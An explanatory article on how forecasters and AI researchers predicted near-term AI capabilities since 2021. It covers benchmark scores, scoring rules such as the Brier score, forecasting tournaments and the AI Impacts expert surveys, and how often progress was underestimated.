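# How experts have underestimated near-term AI capabilities, and what it cost

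## What counts as underestimating AI, and how is a forecast scored?

AI forecasting means making dated, checkable predictions about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. Researchers, professional forecasters and commentators have made many such predictions since 2021, and enough have come due to compare with events. One of the clearest misses was on MATH, a set of competition problems that researchers use to test AI systems. In August 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters in a prize contest expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who commissioned the contest, wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the forecasters "did poorly and underestimated progress".

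A forecast underestimates AI when it predicts that a capability will arrive later, or that a score will be lower, than turns out to be the case. A capability is anything an AI system can demonstrably do, whether or not people use it for that. By this definition, the forecast of 12.7% was an underestimate. How bad it was depends on how likely the forecasters thought a score of 50% or more was, which can't be determined from a single number.

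### What the scores measure

Many of the forecasts that have come due concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Four benchmarks, and one measure that isn't a benchmark, come up often.

- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions, with no answer options to choose from.
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding): multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.
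- FrontierMath: hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes them.
- SWE-bench Verified: real problem reports from open-source software projects, which the system must fix by changing the code. It is among the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.
- METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.

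A time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the system itself works for two hours.

Forecasters call a benchmark saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. When MMLU came out in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and the leading models then bunched together in the high 80s. This history comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the test questions.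 A forecaster can therefore underestimate a model's score without underestimating its underlying ability by as much.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys ask many AI researchers the same questions. They are good evidence of what the field believed on a given date and how widely opinions varied, and repeating the questions a year or two later shows how those opinions changed. They are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because many of the questions concern events decades away and the answers can't be scored yet. The answers also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

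Tournaments add a deadline, a rule for settling each question and a score, often with prize money. They also let researchers compare groups of forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were domain experts, with professional knowledge of the field in question, and others were superforecasters, with a proven record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. But long-range forecasts can't be scored for years. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

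Tournament organisers usually combine the individual forecasts into one, most simply by taking the median, and in that tournament the combined forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual. The usual explanation is that people's errors cancel out. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, says this works only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way. Forecasters may share such a bias about AI.

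Individual public predictions, in interviews, essays and social media posts, reach far more people than tournament results do, but they are the hardest to score. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts with verdicts, marks this one mostly false but adds that it is difficult to judge because AI abilities are uneven. Some people make their predictions easier to score by writing down their criteria in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* contains a prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which anyone can check (several systems got perfect scores). It also predicts that AI would write a text adventure as good as one the author admires, which only the author can judge. People tend to remember striking predictions,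 so a handful of famous failures is weak evidence of how often prominent people were wrong.

Casual remarks and considered forecasts should be counted separately, because Steinhardt's experience suggests that the setting changes the forecast. After the 2022 result, Steinhardt believed that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the contest forecasters had. A year later, the experts who had made formal predictions did better than the generalist forecasters. Steinhardt attributes this partly to selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly to effort, since the earlier forecasts came from hallway conversations and the later ones were numerical predictions with a little money at stake.

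Trend extrapolation assumes that the past rate of change will continue. It requires no theory of how AI works, which makes it a useful baseline for judging human forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions, which ranged from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Assuming no change works well for such questions but very poorly for AI benchmarks.

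The main weakness of extending a trend line is that the forecast depends on which stretch of the data is used. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. Either rate can reasonably be extrapolated, but according to Sarma and colleagues, the slower one puts week-long tasks in the late 2020s, while the faster one puts them as early as late 2026 or early 2027.

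### Medians, intervals and probabilities

When the answer to a question is a number or a date, a careful forecaster gives a range of possible answers and a probability for each part of the range. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A group's median forecast is the one with half the members' forecasts on either side. A 90% interval is a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is the probability that the answer is yes.

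Once the outcome is known, its place in the forecaster's range can be given as a percentile. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast results for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile, meaning that Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so the guess was slightly too high. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, so that guess was slightly too low. Both errors were small. A result at the 99th percentile would be a much larger error, because the forecaster had given only a 1% chance to a higher score.

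A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. A good forecaster will therefore regularly see unlikely events happen. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of fifty events should expect about five of them to happen. Likewise, about one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval, and a forecaster whose intervals always contain the outcome is making them too wide. More often, forecasters make their intervals too narrow. Steinhardt observes that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

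Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many settled questions. There are none for the largest AI question, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it will happen once or not at all. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

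Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by a stated rule. Metaculus compares the rule to a legal contract, because forecasters who read it differently are in effect answering different questions. If nobody can establish what happened, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, it annuls the question. Nobody gets a score in either case.

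The rules on which results count, and by what date, can change the size and even the direction of a forecast's error. The official MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method did not count because it used training data that the rules excluded. The 2022 result, 50.3%, came out on June 30, the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been scored as an overestimate.

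### The Brier score

The commonest way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For an event that happens:

- a forecast of 2% scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96
- a forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56

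A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and domain experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. On the MMLU result, the superforecasters' 7.2% scores 0.86 and the experts' 25% scores 0.56. The experts were less wrong both times, but still did worse than a 50% forecast would have. The same rule penalizes forecasts that are too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems,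 a famous set of hard mathematics problems, during 2025. None did, so that forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 25% and says so expects a score of 0.19. Saying 2% instead, perhaps to sound level-headed, raises the expected score to 0.24, which is worse.

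The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which matters for AI because forecasters gave very low odds to several of the largest surprises. If an event happens, a 2% forecast scores 0.96 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.998, although the second forecaster thought the event twenty times less likely. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, and higher scores are better. The same two forecasts score −3.9 and −6.9 under it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative under any proper rule, since an overconfident forecaster will often beat an honest one on a single question.

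### Low, late, unused, or biased

Capability is often confused with adoption, which is how far people use a capability in ordinary work and life. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right. After electricity reached American factories, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. A forecast that AI would lack an ability is therefore still wrong if AI has the ability but few people use it. Predicting slow adoption does not count as underestimating capability.

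A forecast's error can also be measured by how low it was or how late it was. The contest forecast for MATH was 38 percentage points too low. The same forecasters expected the score to reach about 52% in June 2025, so they were about three years late. The relationship between the two measures depends on how fast scores are changing. On a nearly saturated benchmark, a forecast can be years late but only a few points low. Dates are generally more useful to anyone preparing for a capability, such as a laboratory or a government, because they need to know how much time they have.

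A bias is a consistent error in one direction over many questions, so a single miss doesn't establish one. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each result has an even chance of landing above the median. Four out of four would land above it by luck one time in sixteen, and eight out of eight one time in 256. These odds assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions seldom are. In 2023 GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. Anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 was likely to be too low on both, so counting that as two misses overstates the evidence. The count also has to include errors in the other direction, which attract less attention. On another benchmark in the 2021 contest, which tested how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate tampering, progress was slower than the forecasters had expected.

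## What did tournaments predict before ChatGPT, and what happened?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, three organised exercises had collected dated predictions about AI: Steinhardt's 2021 contest, a series of questions on Metaculus, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed a month before the release. In all three, forecasters underestimated how well language models would score on benchmarks. Their forecasts for other measures of AI progress were often too high.

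### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast.

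Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two tests of machine vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. In adversarial CIFAR-10, a system sorts small photographs into ten categories after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
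| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the four questions were independent, two or more misses would happen about one time in twenty. Steinhardt found the shortfall on CIFAR-10 worrying because resistance to tampering is a safety property. But the shortfall was less than four points and within the 90% interval, so it is weak evidence that safety was falling behind.

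The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Little in the published results of 2021 suggested it was coming. The benchmark's creators, quoted in a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. According to the essay, the forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely.

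The forecasters did expect progress to speed up later. Their forecasts rose to 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. The official result for 2023 was 69.6%. Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a separate Metaculus question, resolved at 94.8%.

The forecasters could have given a wider range without foreseeing Minerva. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Few research groups had tried MATH by August 2021, so the low record score was weak evidence that the problems were out of reach.

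Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job, because the prizes were small and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But a better-paid group did not foresee the jump either. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, using software without that limit. The group had thought there was about a 75% chance that the record in 2026 would still be below the score Minerva reached in 2022.

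The MMLU miss is less clearly a forecasting error than the MATH miss, because the contest software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his entries, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. For MMLU, he saw about a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could have entered a wider range.

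Sarma and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI experts, as well as superforecasters, underestimated benchmark progress. For the first year, the evidence about experts is only anecdotal, because Steinhardt had no dated predictions from other AI researchers. One person told the group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

### The second round

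In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023 and came close on both. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although they had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. Their range for MATH included the result, but the one for MMLU was far too low.

When Steinhardt checked, Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for the following June was 72.5%. That was lower than the 74.2% he had calculated for a model combining the strengths of two existing ones, Minerva and Chinchilla. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

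Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the forecasts, so readers can check whether they were right for the right reasons. For MATH, Steinhardt listed larger models, better training and better step-by-step reasoning as likely improvements, and most of these did contribute. The list left out that newer models would also learn from more data. For MMLU, Steinhardt correctly expected the gains to come from general improvements in language models rather than from work aimed at the test. This suggests the forecasts were not just lucky, though two results are too few to establish skill.

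A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered another explanation in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*. Hypermind showed the current record beside each question, which may have drawn poorly informed forecasters towards it. The participant had skipped the MMLU question because they had inside knowledge of GPT-4's score many months before it became public. Some of the surprise therefore came from secrecy rather than from the pace of research.

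### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest had only four benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had commissioned a much broader set of questions from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. They fell into four groups:

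- scores on AI benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips
- the number of new research papers in particular areas of AI
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of Metaculus' combined forecast, as it stood when the question closed, at which the result fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. A statistical test on all 69 questions showed no clear departure from an even spread.

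When Prieto analysed the groups separately, benchmark results tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts tended to be lower. The economic results were also slightly lower, but by no more than chance could explain. These opposite errors had cancelled out in the combined figures. Someone could therefore cite this tournament as evidence that forecasters are unbiased about AI or that they underestimate it, depending on which questions count as being about AI.

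The benchmark questions are the most relevant to AI capabilities. Prieto suggests that AI may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but doubts that the other questions are good evidence for this. Some asked about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasters who overestimated these numbers were therefore not necessarily expecting too much of AI systems.

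The overestimates were often large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The ranges were therefore too narrow in both directions. Prieto couldn't attribute the biggest misses to bad timing, because none seemed to come from a paper published just before the deadline, as the Minerva result did.

Overall accuracy was poor. About 70% of the forecasts did better than one that spread probability evenly over all the allowed answers. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work despite the prizes. Long-range forecasts were no less accurate than short-range ones. Questions with more forecasters did not get better answers, perhaps because each question already had between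 25 and 100 forecasters.

Earlier evidence from Metaculus doesn't show that forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. A smaller series of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, put to leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias, but only 34 of them had answers, too few to examine benchmarks separately.

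### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half the participants were superforecasters. The rest were domain experts, who typically worked on the risks being forecast at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. However, one participant later reported not noticing anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

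The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other and revise their forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

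In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the results on three language-model benchmarks. One was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcome.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |

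The QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts, who had given it a 43.5% chance. The superforecasters were too low on all three benchmarks. With the Olympiad gold medal included, the experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

The superforecasters' MATH forecasts were even lower in the opening stage, when they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time these forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks some forecasters may have run out of time to take it into account. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, though not by enough, and one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts, who may have learned of Minerva sooner, finished with a median forecast of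 80% for 2024.

Discussion could also make forecasts less accurate. In their final forecasts, both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that the experts had started much higher and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up slightly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending growth with Epoch AI's projection from past trends. The forecasters expected much slower growth, and their ranges did not overlap with Epoch AI's. This doesn't contradict the Metaculus result, because the questions there were about chips and supercomputers rather than spending on training.

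### Different on AI, equal overall

Despite the gap on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions with known outcomes. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

AI was only part of the tournament, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. On the three benchmarks and the Olympiad question, the group probabilities give average Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, a large difference in the experts' favor. But if the two groups had tied on the other 34 questions, the experts' lead over all 38 would have been only about 0.025, and slightly worse scores on those 34 could cancel it.

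The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology because they expected faster progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

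Simple formulas beat individual forecasters partly because many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores slightly worse than a formula that rules it out, and these small losses add up over many questions. Anyone who assumed carbon capture would stay negligible was nearly right, whereas the experts' median forecast was 60 times too high.

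Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The participants were still considerably more skilled than the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

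### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

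The near-term results did not settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four bands by their accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. They therefore don't support using the superforecasters' low forecasts for AI benchmarks as a reason to distrust their low estimates of AI risk. They don't rule out that inference either, because so few of the 38 questions were about AI that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a participant's judgment of AI.

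More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

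## How accurate were AI researchers' own surveys?

Few AI researchers entered the tournaments held before ChatGPT, so the fullest record of what the field expected comes from surveys. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In it, recently published researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and when they will be able to do everything that human workers do. The 2016 estimates for particular tasks have proved fairly accurate. In 2022, however, respondents expected several language abilities to take years, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had them within months.

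### Who answered

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six publication venues and wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 results.

The last two columns of the table show the year by which respondents collectively gave each event a 50% chance of happening. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

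| Round | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth round, in December 2024, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, so for more than two and a half years the newest public figures came from 2023.

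Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, a separate team, surveyed AI researchers in late 2019. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they reported that respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. Respondents gave an even chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task, or almost every task, that people can, would exist by 2060, which barely differed from the 2016 forecast. The team also resurveyed a small group of the 2016 respondents, whose date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could have been due to chance. Researchers did not clearly expect HLMI any sooner than they had three years earlier, even though GPT-2 had been released in between.

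### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of the probability that a task will be feasible over time. Half receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years until the task reaches each one. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that the task will be feasible by the end of each.

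AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The headline date, when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, is different from the median of their own dates, and it can be unstable when opinion is split. Suppose half the respondents are sure that a task will be feasible by 2030 and the other half are sure that it won't be until 2090. The average then stays at 50% for sixty years, and a few changed minds could move the headline date by decades.

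The method also can't produce a date in the past, because every fitted curve starts on the day of the survey. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the later rounds, including any that AI systems could already do. If one of those already achievable tasks got a date a few years ahead, the reason may be partly the method and partly respondents who hadn't kept up.

### Ten milestones

The table below gives each task's forecast date from the first survey round that asked about it. It includes only tasks outside mathematics that AI systems have since arguably done, or that respondents expected by 2027, chosen to cover games, language and code, and physical work. The tasks are not a random sample, so counting the early and late results doesn't give an error rate.

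| Task | Survey | Even chance by | First demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | Not by early 2020 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019, against professionals at six-player tables |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Open; near the top of the rankings in 2019 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2026 | 2020 |
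| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2016 | 2026 | 2022–23, though the standard is debatable |
| Write a high-grade high school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 | By the end of 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Open; slower than people in 2024 |
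| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2027 | Open; driverless on some Texas routes in 2025 |

AI managed all the language and coding tasks earlier than respondents had forecast. It managed laundry later than forecast, and the forecast date for truck driving has not yet arrived. Results for games were mixed. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games about six years ahead of the forecast, but AI missed the forecast date for Angry Birds, which respondents had expected it to master first. This broadly matches the assessment by Planned Obsolescence, which describes the 2016 forecasts as reasonably well calibrated, but too slow on language and programming and too fast on games and robotics.

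Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts, including the mathematical ones, and found an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore counted milestones conservatively and often rounded the experts' probabilities down, which may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. The judgments were also partly subjective. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gave 0.19, before Levermore reconsidered two milestones, including StarCraft.

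The essayist Scott Alexander was more generous in *Through a Glass Darkly*: "Nobody predicted the AI revolution, except for the 352 experts who were asked". The remark is a fair description of how most people thought in 2016. It is weaker as evidence of forecasting skill, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 met several of the language milestones at once. If those two systems had arrived three years later, the 2016 language forecasts would have looked almost exactly right, and if they had arrived three years earlier, the forecasts would have looked much too slow.

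The 2022 respondents had much more evidence of what AI could do, since GPT-3 was two years old and OpenAI's Codex was already writing Python. They still predicted that AI would need about three years to be able to answer open-ended factual questions, and GPT-4 could arguably do it after about eight months. This error was smaller in years than the one made in 2016, but proportionally larger. The 2016 respondents expected a wait of ten years and it took nearly seven, while the 2022 respondents overestimated the wait by a factor of four.

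The strangest forecasts were for writing simple algorithms in Python. The 2016 group expected AI to do this by 2024, the 2022 group by about 2027, and the 2023 group by about 2025. The last two dates are years after Codex was released. The survey method can't return a past date, which explains some of this but hardly a five-year delay. Some respondents may have had a stricter standard in mind, or may not have tried the new tools.

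### What counts as arrival

Respondents to the survey estimate when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task was feasible by that date, but the task may have become feasible earlier.

This makes early results stronger evidence than late ones. If a system does a task before the forecast date, the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without a demonstration, the forecast may have been too early, or perhaps no well-funded laboratory tried. Few companies have much reason to master Angry Birds, although *Atari early* reports that the website of an annual contest for it cites the survey as a reason for entrants to do better. Folding laundry is better evidence of slow progress, because several robotics companies have worked hard on it.

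The full wording of the tasks leaves other dates open:

- **StarCraft.** The system must play from video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which outranked 99.8% of active human players in 2019, received data from the game directly, and it did not beat the very best players half the time.
- **Python.** The system should work from a description of a sorted list and a few examples. Codex had seen many sorting programs in training, so it may have been recalling one.
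- **Factual questions.** The answers must be better than those of an expert with internet access. GPT-4 wrote fluent answers to such questions in 2023 but also made things up, so a strict judge might choose a later date.
- **Laundry.** The robot must match a typical shop employee in quality and speed. The company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes from a dryer in 2024, but it was slow.

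Some newer forecasts may turn out much worse than those in the table. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able, by about 2042, to carry out a machine learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. In 2025, a paper written by a system from the company Sakana AI passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, one of the six venues from which the survey draws its respondents. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference, so the paper didn't meet the survey's standard, but it came 17 years before the forecast date.

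### The thirteen-year move

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

Neither a change in who answered nor a change in wording explains the shift. The wording stayed the same, and where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same views as the full sample.

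Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecast. One large revision is consistent with that, because surprises happen. The jump also looks smaller when expressed as a probability. The 2022 group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, the year by which the 2023 group gave 50%. So the probability for that year rose from roughly a third to a half after fourteen months of news.

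The jump in the date looks so large because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in probability moves the date for a 50% chance by many years. The 2060 figure was never precise enough to plan around. Anyone who did so in 2022 saw the expected time remaining shrink by about a third in little more than a year. This doesn't show that 2060 was wrong, since HLMI has not arrived and 2047 could prove just as far off. The date for a 10% chance moved slightly later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 one.

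Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that remained, the two sets of forecasts should have moved by more similar amounts. It seems more likely that they relied on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and that ChatGPT changed that impression.

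### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 survey's forecast for when machines could do every occupation is 69 years later than its forecast for when they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was even larger in 2016 and 2022. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

The two questions went to different groups, chosen at random from the same pool of respondents, so the difference doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. The groups were also too large for chance to explain the difference, with 1,714 answers to one question and 774 to the other.

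The effect is strong in the individual answers. The median estimate for when there would be an even chance of HLMI was 20 years, compared with 70 years for the automation of every occupation. Among respondents who were given fixed periods, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of full automation within 50 years was only 10%.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several:

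- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks.
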